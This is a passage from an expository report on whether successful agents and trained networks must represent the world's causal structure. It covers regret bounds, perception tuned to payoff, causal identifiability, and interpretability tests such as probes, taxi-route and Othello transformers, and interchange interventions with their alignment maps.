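Even an agent that is only a tenth as likely to succeed as the best one must have an accurate model if its goals are long enough. But the bound is weak for rare events. If the button had a one-in-a-thousand chance of jamming, an agent with *n* = 101 and δ = 0.1 could be wrong about that probability by almost 0.005, so it might not need to know that the button can jam. Agents that pursue only immediate goals need no such model, because to reach a state in one step they only need to know which action is most likely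 to lead there, not how likely it is to do so.

Richens and colleagues also tested the procedure on agents that did not meet the theorem's assumptions, trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. At every goal length, each agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's bound was useless. But average regret was low, and the average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*.

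Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves a result for agents of this kind, which only have to do well on average and may choose at random. The average error of the recovered model is at most

*t*/√*n* + *r*/*c*, plus a term that shrinks like 1/*n*.

Here *r* is the average regret, and *t* and *c* are constants that depend on how lopsided a choice must be to count as clear. One setting gives *t* ≈ 1.73 and *c* ≈ 0.67. With these values and an average regret of 0.04, the second part is 0.06, regardless of how long the goals are. Long goals therefore guarantee less when an agent is good only on average, because it can keep failing on the same few goals.

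### How much of this is causal?

An agent's own actions are interventions on its environment, so a model of their effects is partly a causal model. But the model can leave out causal relations among things that change at the same moment. Suppose pressing a button makes a lamp light and a buzzer sound together. Either the current reaches the buzzer through the lamp or it reaches the lamp through the buzzer. An agent can achieve every goal involving the lamp and the buzzer without knowing which, unless it has to cope with a change in the wiring.

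Richens and colleagues conclude from this that adapting to new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than reaching new goals in a familiar one. The causal relations a system must have captured depend on which changes and goals it can handle, so success at many goals in a stable environment doesn't show that it has captured them all.

Nayebi identifies another limit. Suppose two medicines each cure half of all patients. They might cure the same half or opposite halves, and a trial that gives each patient only one medicine can't show which. An agent could know exactly what each medicine does on average and still not know whether a patient whom the first one failed to cure would have recovered with the second. This report defines causal structure as facts about what interventions would change, so the agent could still have a perfect model. A stricter definition would also require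 it to know what would have happened to the same patient with the other medicine.

These theorems show that someone could calculate a causal model from an agent's *policy*, the rule that determines what it does in each situation. But the agent's inner states need not be arranged like the causes they represent. In principle, the agent could look up a good decision for every situation in a vast table, without using any relation between entries.

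Richens and colleagues accept that their theorem doesn't show how an agent uses the model, such as whether the agent plans with it. They add that an agent's inner activity determines its policy, so that activity must encode the model too. This is true, but the activity can encode the model without sharing its structure, just as a coded message can describe a town's layout without being arranged like a map.

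Limited memory gives some reason to expect an agent's inner states to have a structure that it can use. A network with a few thousand connections can't store a separate answer for each of a billion situations, so it has to reuse what they have in common. In a related result, Nayebi proves that if two agents have almost no regret and make no unnecessary distinctions, they must group situations in the same way when making decisions, although they may encode the groups differently. This supports the idea that successful systems become alike, but only in the distinctions they need to achieve their goals.

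### Perception tuned to payoff

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman argues that natural selection favours useful perceptions, which are generally not accurate. In *Natural selection and veridical perceptions* (2010), Justin Mark, Brian Marion and Hoffman simulated animals that competed for territories with different amounts of resources. Some saw the true amounts, while others saw only a few categories tuned to the payoff. When seeing more detail took more energy, the second kind could drive the first to extinction.

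*The Interface Theory of Perception* (2015), by Hoffman, Manish Singh and Chetan Prakash, also describes simulated robots that evolved through a *genetic algorithm*, which copies successful strategies with random changes. A robot's payoff rose with the amount of a resource up to a middling level and then fell. The robots evolved to see colours that corresponded to the payoff rather than the amount of the resource.

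A small example shows why this happens. Suppose each patch of ground has between 0 and 10 units of salt, all equally likely, and the payoffs for these amounts are 0, 1, 3, 6, 9, 10, 9, 6, 3, 1 and 0. An animal chooses between two patches and can see only two colours. If it sees one colour for 0 to 5 units and the other for 6 to 10, the colours preserve the order of the amounts, and its average payoff is 4.6. If it sees one colour for 3 to 7 units and the other for both extremes, its average payoff is 6.0, although it can't distinguish a patch with no salt from one with ten units.

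This result depends on the animal always needing a middling amount. Suppose its needs vary, so that it sometimes does best with as much salt as possible and sometimes with as little. Its payoff is then the amount itself, or ten minus the amount. The animal knows what it needs at the moment, but its colours stay the same:

| What the animal needs | Colours follow the amount | Colours follow the payoff for middling amounts |
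|---|---|---|
| A middling amount | 4.6 | 6.0 |
| As much as possible | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| As little as possible | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Average of the three | 5.8 | 5.3 |

When the animals have all three needs, the one that sees the order of the amounts does better. Marlene Berke and colleagues found the same pattern in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (2022). In their evolutionary simulations, creatures' goals changed while their perception stayed fixed, and more varied goals favoured more truthful perception. Like the theorem about agents with many goals, this result links fidelity to the variety of tasks.

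In *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth* (2019), the philosopher Manolo Martínez argues that Hoffman's simulations work only because each animal relies on a single cue. Many animals instead combine information from several sources to judge what is useful. For example, the value of a pool depends on how much water it contains, which the animal can see, and on how thirsty the animal is, which it senses from its own body. To combine the two, the animal needs a state that corresponds to the amount of water, however thirsty it is.

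Colours tuned to the payoff are also a poor guide to the effects of interventions. Suppose rain washes one unit of salt into a patch. The payoff rises from 1 to 3 if the patch had one unit, and falls from 1 to 0 if it had nine. An animal that sees payoffs can't predict which will happen because both patches start out the same colour, just as a model that contains only total cholesterol can't predict the effect of a diet. An animal whose colours follow the amount of salt could learn that extra salt always makes a high-salt patch worse and usually improves a low-salt one.

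These replies don't show that animals generally see the world as it is. An animal with only one need, or with very little energy for seeing, could still do better with perceptions tuned to payoff than with accurate ones. And the simulations test whether animals perceive amounts correctly, which is easier than learning what causes what.

The philosopher Kathleen Akins raised a similar problem for real senses in *Of Sensory Systems and the "Aboutness" of Mental States* (1996). Human skin has separate receptors for warmth and cold, spread unevenly over the body. Their response depends on the skin's earlier temperature and on how fast that temperature changes. After one hand has been in hot water and the other in cold, the same lukewarm water feels cool to the first and warm to the second. Akins calls such senses *narcissistic* because they signal what a stimulus means for the animal's own body.

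These signals have poor fidelity to the water's temperature, but they may correspond well to something else, such as how fast the skin is gaining or losing heat, which also depends on the skin's own temperature. The brain could also combine them with other signals to estimate the water's temperature. Akins's example is therefore a good reason not to assume that each sensory state corresponds to a familiar property of the outside world, but it doesn't show how well the brain's later states correspond to such properties.

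### Why passive data are not enough

Observational data often can't show which of several causal graphs is right. The problem is worse when the causes are hidden, because the learner must work out what the variables are as well as how they affect one another.

Suppose two loudspeakers produce independent signals, *u* and *v*, and two microphones record *u* + *v* and *u* − *v*. If both signals follow bell curves of the same width, the two recordings are also independent and follow bell curves, just as they would if each microphone had picked up a separate loudspeaker. A learner with only the recordings could predict their distribution perfectly under either hypothesis, but it could not determine which was true, however many more recordings it received.

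Suppose each signal is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1. If the first microphone records a value near 2, both signals must be near 1, so the second microphone must record a value near 0. If each microphone had its own loudspeaker, the second recording wouldn't depend on the first. The recordings can therefore distinguish the hypotheses if the learner correctly assumes that the signals are independent and that the microphones only add or subtract them.

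An intervention makes the difference much easier to see. If someone switches off one loudspeaker, both recordings change under the first hypothesis, but only one changes under the second. In *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (2023), Chandler Squires and colleagues prove that one intervention on each hidden cause is enough to identify them all when the causes affect one another, and the measurements, through weighted sums. Without an intervention on every hidden cause, some different models may remain indistinguishable.

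The same problem limits the theorems about agents. If a disease and a cough occur together, Richens and Everitt explain, data from one hospital generally can't show which causes the other. An agent that adapts to changes in both must have worked out which causes the other, either from its training data or with the help of a correct assumption. Data from a changed setting may be enough. If a vaccine makes the disease less common and coughs become less common too, that is evidence that the disease causes coughs, even if nobody in the new setting records which patients have the disease.

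Training an agent for success gives it a reason to learn a causal model but doesn't guarantee that it can learn one. Nayebi adds that when an agent sees only part of its environment, different hidden mechanisms can produce the same observations in every test of limited length. Such an agent must remember enough to distinguish pasts that lead to clearly different futures, but it doesn't have to identify the hidden mechanism.

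### Liu's predictive-causal gap

Liu (2026), in *The Predictive-Causal Gap*, makes a much stronger claim against causal fidelity: that training for prediction pushes networks away from it. In most of the experiments, a small network receives two numbers, *s* and *e*, and turns them into a single number, its code. Training adjusts the network so that each value of the code predicts the next one. Liu designates *s* as the "system" that the network should model and *e* as its "environment". "Causal fidelity" is then the share of the code's sensitivity that goes to *s*:

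(change in code per unit of *s*) / (change per unit of *s* + change per unit of *e*),

where each change counts as positive. Across 2,695 training runs, the mean was 0.49, and only 2.5 per cent of runs scored above 0.70. Liu concludes that the best predictors follow the environment instead of the system, and that larger networks can't solve the problem.

This score isn't a measure of structural match, because it compares no relation among the network's states with any relation in the world. It can even penalise a network for representing a real cause. In Liu's main example,

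next *s* = 0.05*s* − 0.90*e* + noise

next *e* = 0.98*e* + noise.

A code scores 1 only if it does not depend on the environment at all, even though the environment is the main cause of the system's next state. Liu calculates that the best code for predicting the next *s* consists almost entirely of *e*. A mean of 0.49 is also unsurprising, because a network whose random starting weights treat its two inputs alike has an expected score of 0.5 before any training.

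There is a further problem with what the networks learn to do. In the example, the best code gives *s* a weight of about 0.72 and *e* a weight of about 0.69. Liu reports that its average squared error is 0.074, well below the errors of codes that use only one variable. The variance of each code, which Liu's figures also determine, shows how much there was to predict:

| Code | Variance | Squared error | Share of next value predicted |
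|---|---|---|---|
| Only *s* | 2.31 | 0.174 | 92% |
| Only *e* | 2.53 | 0.100 | 96% |
| Liu's best code | 0.074 | 0.074 | 0.2% |

The best code predicts almost nothing about its own next value. Because *s* and *e* nearly always move in opposite directions, adding them in similar proportions almost cancels them out, so the sum hardly varies. Always guessing its average would therefore give a small error. This means the objective rewards codes for hardly varying, whether or not they contain useful information. This code also gives slightly more weight to *s* than to *e*, which contradicts the theorem it is supposed to prove, that the best code gives more weight to *e*.

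The networks' low errors may have a similar explanation. Liu fixes the overall size of the weights in the simple codes but describes no such limit for the networks, so a network could divide its error by four by halving all its outputs. The networks' errors were on average 99.3 per cent lower than those of the best simple codes, but this may only mean that the networks' outputs were smaller. The paper also lists results for some settings that its selection rule excludes, so it is unclear which systems the average covers.

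In a separate experiment, Liu avoided the problem of shrinking codes by training networks to predict measured quantities. The networks learned from a simulated oscillator whose position, *s*, depended partly on a randomly drifting environment, *e*. Fifty-one networks predicted both variables and 49 predicted only the position. Liu classified a network as environment-dominant if its most *e*-related inner unit correlated with *e* more strongly than its most *s*-related unit did with *s*. In the first group, 55 per cent of networks were environment-dominant, compared with 24 per cent in the second. But most of the differences in correlation were tiny. When Liu required the correlation with *e* to be 5 per cent larger, only one network in the first group qualified, and none in the second.

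Liu puts more weight on what happened when the environment changed. The typical error of the networks that predicted both variables rose to 1.82 times its former level, and that of the others stayed the same. But the change included doubling the random noise in *e*, which no network could have predicted. In each time step, the unpredictable part of *s* has a variance of 0.000225. For *e*, it rises from 0.0001 to 0.0004. If each network's score covered the variables it had to predict, even a perfect predictor of both would have seen its error grow by a factor of

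(0.000225 + 0.0004) / (0.000225 + 0.0001) ≈ 1.92,

while a perfect predictor of *s* alone would have seen no change. The result therefore doesn't show that the first group had learned worse representations.

An objective that rewards only prediction doesn't favour the variables a designer cares about, so a network may devote its limited capacity to others that are easier to predict. The oscillator results are consistent with a slight tendency of this kind, but they don't show that prediction leads networks away from causal structure, especially since *e* does affect *s* in the systems Liu studied.

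### Choosing how finely to represent effects

A learner with limited capacity also has to decide how much detail to include. *What Is Worth Representing?* (Dai, Gopnik and colleagues, 2026) studied this choice in people learning causal relations by experiment. Seventy participants played an alchemy game with flasks that differed in temperature, colour and weight. At each step, they chose whether to see effects in coarse, medium or fine detail, then set one property of one flask and saw how the others changed. Finer observations distinguished more values but contained more noise. Afterwards, they drew a causal graph and tried to reach goals such as bringing a flask to a particular weight.

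Participants chose medium detail 43 per cent of the time, fine detail 38 per cent and coarse detail 19 per cent. Over the four tasks, medium choices rose from 35 to 46 per cent, while coarse choices fell from 25 to 17 per cent. If people had only wanted to save effort, they should have chosen coarse detail more often as the tasks went on. Reaction times were nearly the same at all three levels, so medium detail doesn't seem to have been easier to process.

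People who more often chose medium detail reached more goals, and those who more often chose fine detail reached fewer. The correlation for medium detail was only 0.24, which corresponds to about 6 per cent of the variation in goals reached. It doesn't show that choosing medium detail caused the success, because more careful participants might have both chosen it more often and planned better.

To explain the choices, Dai and colleagues propose a measure called *representational empowerment*. It is high when a learner can reliably change its model in ways that lead to many different later models, in practice models that achieve different goals. This measure was better than a rule of gaining as much information as possible at predicting how much detail people chose. However, a measure of how much control an action gives over the world better predicted which flask they changed.

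In simulations of learners that followed these rules, using representational empowerment to choose how to represent the effects did more to help them recover the necessary causal structure and succeed on later tasks than the way they explored. In both studies the learners sought a model that was good enough for their goals, which needn't be the most detailed one. But someone who wants to move a flask's weight by one level has to distinguish neighbouring levels, and a model that groups them together wouldn't let her predict whether her intervention would work.

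## Measuring fidelity by intervening on inner states

Even if someone could calculate a causal model from an agent's choices, the agent's inner states might not share that model's structure. An investigator can test this by recording the states and looking for a match with the world. A better test is to change a state and check whether the system then behaves as it would if the state represented what she thinks it does.

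### Decoding and use

A *decoder*, or probe, is a small program that learns to predict something about the world from a system's inner activity. If a decoder can predict the air pressure from a network's middle layer, that layer must contain information about air pressure, but the network may never use it. The decoder may also do some of the computation itself. If one unit's activity follows the kitchen temperature and another's follows the bedroom temperature, a decoder can learn to report the difference even if the network never calculates it.

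Baker, Lansdell and Kording (2021), in *A Philosophical Understanding of Representation for Neuroscience*, object that neuroscientists often call activity a representation just because it correlates with a stimulus. They propose that the activity must also affect behaviour, and that the animal must be unable to produce the behaviour without it. It must also have a function that determines when it misrepresents. For example, many animals flee from a dark shape that grows quickly. Their neural activity may correlate best with the growing shape, but fleeing is useful because such shapes are often predators, so correlation alone can't show whether the activity represents the shape or the predator.

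Requiring exclusivity seems too strict for animals that have a backup. A rat that can follow either its inner map or a scent trail might still find the food without the map, but this wouldn't show that it never used the map.

Thomson and Piccinini (2018) argue in *Neural Representations Observed* that neuroscientists routinely observe and manipulate representations. They accept that it is harder to show what neural activity does than what it correlates with. To show what it does, researchers usually have to destroy some tissue, pass a current through it, or use *optogenetics*, in which light switches genetically selected neurons on or off.

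In a 1990 experiment, Daniel Salzman, Kenneth Britten and William Newsome trained monkeys to judge which way a cloud of flickering dots was drifting. In a visual area called MT, neighbouring neurons respond to similar directions of motion. When the researchers passed a weak current through one spot in this area, the monkeys more often reported motion in the direction that the neurons there respond to.

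The current changed which position on the map was active, but not the map's layout. The result is good evidence that the monkeys' brains used the positions. To show that a brain also uses the relations among positions, an experimenter would have to distort those relations, as in Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's imagined experiment on the rat's place cells.

### The Othello networks

Such experiments are easier in artificial networks, because an investigator can set any unit to any value. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained networks on records of Othello, a game played with black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. The networks learned to predict the next move from the list of earlier moves, without any input showing the board. Yet a decoder could identify which squares held which discs from the networks' inner activity. When Li and colleagues edited that activity to encode a different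 board, the predicted moves changed to fit the new board.

Later work complicated this result. Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a simple decoder works much better if it labels discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. Another group concluded that an Othello network's computations were closer to a "bag of heuristics" than to a coherent model of the game, as Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) report in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*

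Vafa and colleagues tested whether a trained network relies on the board when it learns something new. They labelled every possible board 0 or 1 at random, retrained the network on a few labelled games, and recorded its answers for other games. A network that relies on the board should give the same answer for two games that lead to the same board, and often give different answers for games that lead to different boards. They scored each tendency separately, with 1 as the best score. For comparison, they trained a network with random starting weights on the labels alone.

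| Network | Same answer for the same board | Different answers for different boards |
|---|---|---|
| Already trained on Othello | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Random starting weights | 0.71 | 0.84 |

Training on Othello made this network no better at treating identical boards alike and worse at distinguishing different ones. Vafa and colleagues found that such networks tend to group boards that allow the same next moves, and this grouping is often enough to predict a legal move.

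This is consistent with Li and colleagues' experiment, because a network may use its encoding of the board to choose moves but not to learn random labels. Fidelity can differ between uses, as with the brain area that one part of the brain uses for shape and another for motion.

### Swapping inner states

Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed a more systematic test, which Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) examine in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. It starts with a causal model of how a network might solve a task, and pairs each inner variable of the model with part of the network's activity. An *interchange intervention* then has four steps:

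1. Run the network on two inputs, a base and a source.
2. Run it on the base again, but replace the activity paired with one variable by the activity from the source.
3. Make the same replacement in the causal model.
4. Check whether the network and the model give the same output.

The score is the share of swaps for which the outputs of the causal model and the network agree. In effect, this tests whether the causal model is a faithful abstraction of the network.

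Suppose the task is to add three digits, *x*, *y* and *z*, and the model computes

*s* = *x* + *y*, then total = *s* + *z*.

Network A has a unit whose activity equals *x* + *y*, to which it adds *z*. Network B instead has a unit for *y* + *z*, to which it adds *x*. Both always give the right total, so their ordinary behaviour can't distinguish them.

Let the base be (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 7). In the model, replacing *s* with its value from the source gives 9 + 3 = 12. Network A also gives 12. If we pair *s* with network B's unit, the swap copies 5 + 7 = 12 into it, and the network adds the base's *x* to get 13, so B doesn't follow the model.

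B can still agree with the model by luck when *x* − *z* is the same for both inputs. This happens on 6.7 per cent of swaps if each digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, and on 37.5 per cent if each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A score therefore means little unless we know which swaps the investigator tried and how often a wrong network would pass.

A network may also spread a variable over several units. Suppose network C has two units, with activities *s* + *z* and *s* − *z*, and outputs the activity of the first. The activities are (6, 0) for the base and (16, 2) for the source. Copying the first unit's activity from the source would give 16, which is wrong. But half the sum of the two activities is *s*, and half their difference is *z*. If we convert the activities to *s* and *z*, replace the base's *s* with the source's, and convert back, the activities become (12, 6),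 and the network outputs 12. The rule for converting activities into variables is called the *alignment map*.

A perfect score shows that the network works like the causal model, but the causal model itself may be wrong. A network that implements the weather graph with the reversed arrow could score 100 per cent against that graph and still predict a storm when someone tapes the barometer needle down. Measuring fidelity to the world's causal structure therefore requires a causal model that correctly predicts the effects of interventions in the world.

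### Routes through Manhattan

An investigator needs a guess about how the network works to run a swap, but not to test the network's behaviour. Behavioural tests can also be much more demanding than checking one prediction at a time. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of Connect Four to show why checking single predictions can be too weak a test. Players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs, and a move is legal as long as the column isn't full. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, although it has no information about the board.

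Their main experiment used taxi rides in Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained *transformers*, the type of network behind most language models, to continue a ride given its origin, its destination and the turns so far. Some networks learned from shortest routes, some from shortest routes with varying traffic, and some from random walks. This world has a simple causal structure, in which the streets determine where each turn would take the taxi.

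The networks seemed to have learned the street map. Nearly all their predicted turns were legal, and a decoder could usually find the taxi's location. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97 per cent of new pairs of places.

Vafa and colleagues then tested longer continuations. Two rides that reach the same intersection with the same destination should allow the same further routes, and the *compression* score is the share of such pairs that the network treats alike. Rides that reach different intersections should differ in some further routes. *Distinction recall* is the share of these true differences that the network reproduces, and *distinction precision* is the share of the differences the network produces that are true.

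| Training data | Legal next turn | Location decoded | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest routes | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| With traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

They also drew the street map that the random-walk network's routes implied. Wherever a route was impossible, their program added the street that would explain as many of its later turns as possible. The resulting map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. When the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the same rate, the map stayed much closer to the real one, so random errors couldn't explain the network's map.

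Detours also reduced performance. When random legal turns replaced 10 per cent of the turns, the network trained on shortest routes completed only 8 per cent of rides legally. The random-walk network still completed all of them, but its success rate fell to 74 per cent when three quarters of the turns were random, and to 51 per cent when the forced turns were those to which it assigned the lowest probability.

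The compression score is strict. For each pair of rides, Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 continuations of one ride and counted the pair as a failure if the network rejected any of them after the other ride. If each continuation had an independent 2.3 per cent chance of failing, about half of all pairs would fail, because 0.977³⁰ ≈ 0.50. A network could therefore score 0.50 while handling most continuations correctly.

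The scores still distinguished Li and colleagues' two Othello networks, both of which had done well on earlier tests. Compression was 0.98 for the network trained on randomly generated games and 0.00 for the one trained on championship games. When random legal moves replaced a tenth of the moves, the first network still played legally in 97 per cent of games and the second in only 5 per cent. As with the theorems about agents, varied experience seems to have produced more structure.

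### Looking inside the taxi network

A network can make errors because its internal map is inaccurate or because it loses track of its position on an accurate map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activity inside the random-walk network to find out which had happened. For each intersection, they averaged the network's activity when the taxi was there and subtracted the overall average to get a list of numbers, or *vector*. By comparing new activity with these vectors, they could identify the taxi's location with at least 90 per cent accuracy for 99.6 per cent of intersections.

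To test whether the network used this information, the researchers changed the taxi's location as represented in the network's activity. When the taxi was at an intersection X, one turn from its destination, they subtracted the vector for X and added the vector for T, another intersection one turn from the destination but requiring a different turn. The network then chose the right turn for T in 93 per cent of 200 cases. It did so in 8 per cent when they used the vectors of random intersections, and in none when they left the activity unchanged.

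This shows that the network uses positions on its map. Beckmann and colleagues also tested the streets between them. They inserted an intersection's vector, gave the network a turn, and checked which intersection's activity grew most. For 76.6 per cent of streets, it was the intersection that the street leads to. This test is closer to what structural representation requires, because it checks whether one inner state leads to another as one place leads to the next.

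They trace the failures to the way the network stores its map. The vectors for 4,516 intersections mostly share a small part of the network's activity, so they overlap. When the signal for the true location weakens, the vector for another intersection can become more active, and the network then predicts a turn that is legal there. This happens mainly when the taxi has made at least 60 turns and has at least 20 to go. Such situations made up 0.1 per cent of those in training and 5.4 per cent in a test similar to the one that produced the strange map.

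The compression test also measures this. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of rides, of which 94 failed. In every pair, they could read the correct shared intersection from the network's activity after both rides. When they lengthened the continuations without changing the rides, compression fell from 0.98 to 0.17, so the score depended heavily on what happened after the two rides met.

Their strongest evidence comes from a repair. After every turn, they added the vector for the taxi's true location:

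| Test | Before | After | Share of the shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rides with no illegal turn | 91.5% | 97.3% | 68% |
| Success with detours | 63.1% | 71.9% | 24% |
| Compression | 0.524 | 0.691 | 35% |

The repair supports their explanation, but it leaves most of the shortfall in the last two tests. A better repair might remove more, or the network may have other faults. Their defence also doesn't extend to the taxi network trained on shortest routes, where they could reliably identify the location for only 12.7 per cent of intersections. Vafa and colleagues' conclusion therefore seems right for that network.

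The study also shows how comparing distances differs from intervening. Intersections that allow the same turns have more similar vectors than neighbouring intersections do. Someone who compared distances between vectors with distances in Manhattan might therefore conclude that the map was poor, even though the network follows most streets correctly. The arrangement even helps the network, because confusing two intersections that allow the same turns does no immediate harm.

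Changing what a network learns to predict may improve its map. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes taxi networks that also learned to predict their own next inner state. Their compression score was 0.71, higher than that of networks trained with other objectives. Beckmann and colleagues compared two smaller networks and found that a decoder could recover 95 per cent of the streets from the one trained this way, up from 82 per cent for the other.

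### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

In their 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that predicts planetary orbits also learns the law of gravity. Johannes Kepler described the orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict them. Isaac Newton later explained them by a force between the planet and the sun:

*F* = *G* × *m*₁ × *m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Halving the distance therefore makes the force four times as strong.

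The researchers trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of new orbits had an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. They then retrained it to predict forces and searched for the formula that best fitted its answers. In five samples of solar systems, they found five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One was

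*F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × *m*₁)),

under which the distance makes no difference at all. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time. This shows that the search for formulas worked, but the comparison model had an easier task because it didn't have to extract those quantities from a sequence of positions.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) partly blame the way the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network gave each bin its own code. These codes started out random, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours, and it did so only roughly. A linear decoder could recover the coordinates from the codes with an *R*² of about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds.

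Liu and colleagues therefore trained new networks on continuous coordinates, adding some noise so the networks would learn to tolerate their own small errors. They also varied how many past positions a network could use, then tried to decode both the force and the shape of the ellipse:

| Past positions available | *R*² for the force | *R*² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
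| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

They conclude that a network with a short memory becomes Newtonian and one with a long memory becomes Keplerian. The long-memory networks predicted future positions better, so training for accurate forecasts alone would favour the Keplerian networks, which represent the cause of the motion less faithfully.

However, this evidence comes only from decoders. For short time steps, the force on a planet is roughly proportional to

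next position − 2 × current position + previous position.

A linear decoder with access to all three positions can itself calculate the direction and strength of the force. Decoding the force from a network that predicts well from two positions is therefore weak evidence that the network computes the force to make its prediction. One test is to double the decoded force inside the network and check whether the predicted path bends twice as much.

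Changes to the world would also be informative. Suppose a collision knocks a planet onto a new orbit. A network that uses only the last two positions should soon predict correctly again, while one that fits an ellipse to 100 positions would mix positions from the old and new orbits. But if the sun lost half its mass, both networks would probably fail, because the sun's mass was the same in every orbit they learned from. Even a network that computes the force may have learned only part of the causal structure that Newton's law describes.

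### Unrestricted alignment maps

Interchange interventions depend on the alignment map, even though they change the network's activity and so seem to avoid the weaknesses of decoders. Sutter and colleagues prove that if this map can be as complicated as we like, almost any network matches almost any algorithm perfectly.

The proof makes five assumptions. The set of possible inputs must be countable, as it is for written text. Each layer must preserve the differences between all inputs, and it must be possible to produce every output by setting a layer's activity. The network must have enough parts, in the right order, to pair with the steps of the algorithm. The network must also solve the task.

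Network B from the addition example shows roughly why this works. If every input produces a different inner state, a complicated map can recover *x*, *y* and *z* from the state and calculate *x* + *y* itself. After the swap above, the map can calculate that the answer should be 12 and produce an inner state for which B outputs 12, such as its state for (3, 4, 5). B's output then matches the model's on every swap, although B never adds *x* and *y*. As with Newman's arbitrary relations, the structure that the investigator claims to find in B comes from the map she supplied.

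Sutter and colleagues also showed that networks can learn such maps in practice. In one task, a network received two pairs of items and had to decide whether the pairs were of the same type, with equal items in both or unequal items in both. The researchers used a complicated map and obtained a score above 80 per cent even for an untrained network with random weights.

They then tested language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm had one inner variable, which recorded the order of the names. Complicated maps gave perfect scores for untrained models of every size tested, and could also align the algorithm with trained models too small to learn the task. These scores can't be evidence that the models used the algorithm, since the models couldn't do the task.

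### Which maps are justified?

A common restriction is to allow only *linear* maps, which combine activities by weighted sums, as in network C. One reason to prefer them is that units in the next layer typically begin by adding up weighted activities, so they can use a variable stored this way directly. Another is that in the largest language model, scores with linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while scores with the most complicated map were nearly perfect from the start.

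Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't turn it into a formal argument. They cite evidence that networks store some information nonlinearly, which a linear map could miss. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, so they too may have learned part of the task.

Another approach is to test the map on cases it hasn't seen. In the language-model experiment, the complicated map scored low when tested on names it wasn't trained on, as we would expect if it had memorised how to handle particular names. A map that works for new names is more likely to reflect something in the network, although a powerful map could still learn a general rule that the network doesn't use.

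The best justification for a choice of alignment map seems to come from the idea of exploitable structure. If the aim is to find relations that the system itself uses, the map should do no more than the system's later processing does. This supports a nearly linear map for a network whose next layer only adds weighted activities and applies a threshold. The limit isn't exact, because several layers together can use a more complicated code, but it makes the choice of map depend partly on facts about the network. An investigator can support that choice by showing that much simpler maps fail and that the same map fails on an untrained network.

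A swap may also produce an inner state that the network would never normally enter. Geiger and colleagues take the replacement values from runs on real inputs, but combining part of one run with part of another can still create an unusual state. If the network then behaves strangely, its behaviour may be weak evidence of how it normally works.

### What a fidelity score must state

A statement such as "this network is 93 per cent faithful" is incomplete. The experiment that moved the taxi from one intersection to another shows what someone would need to add:

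| What to state | In the taxi experiment |
|---|---|
| Target variables | The taxi's current intersection |
| Alignment map | One vector per intersection, from its average activity in one layer |
| Set of interventions | Moving the taxi between intersections one turn from the destination, in 200 cases |
| Error weights | Each next turn is right or wrong, and all cases count equally |
| Baseline | 8% with random intersections and 0% with no change |

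Changing any of these can change the score. When the vectors came from a trained decoder instead of from averages, the taxi experiment succeeded in at most 59 per cent of cases, although the network and the target were the same. Beckmann and colleagues also chose how strongly to apply the vectors by trying 25 combinations on the same 200 cases, and success ranged from 49 to 93 per cent. The best result is probably a little optimistic because they selected it using the same cases on which they measured it.

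They then tested 4,202 intersections in nearly 25,000 cases. The method worked at least once for 99.3 per cent of the intersections, more than half the time for 94.0 per cent, and every time for 65.8 per cent. Which figure matters depends on how serious an occasional failure would be. If some wrong turns are more serious than others, the score should weight them more heavily, since an illegal turn ends a ride while a legal but wrong one may only make it longer.

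The baseline determines how impressive a score is. One way to take it into account is

adjusted score = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline),

which is 0 at the baseline and 1 for a perfect score. With random intersections as the baseline, the taxi network's score of 0.93 becomes 0.92. But suppose a complicated alignment map scored 0.90 on a trained network and 0.80 on an untrained one. The adjusted score would be only 0.50, because the map could achieve most of the original score on a network that had learned nothing.
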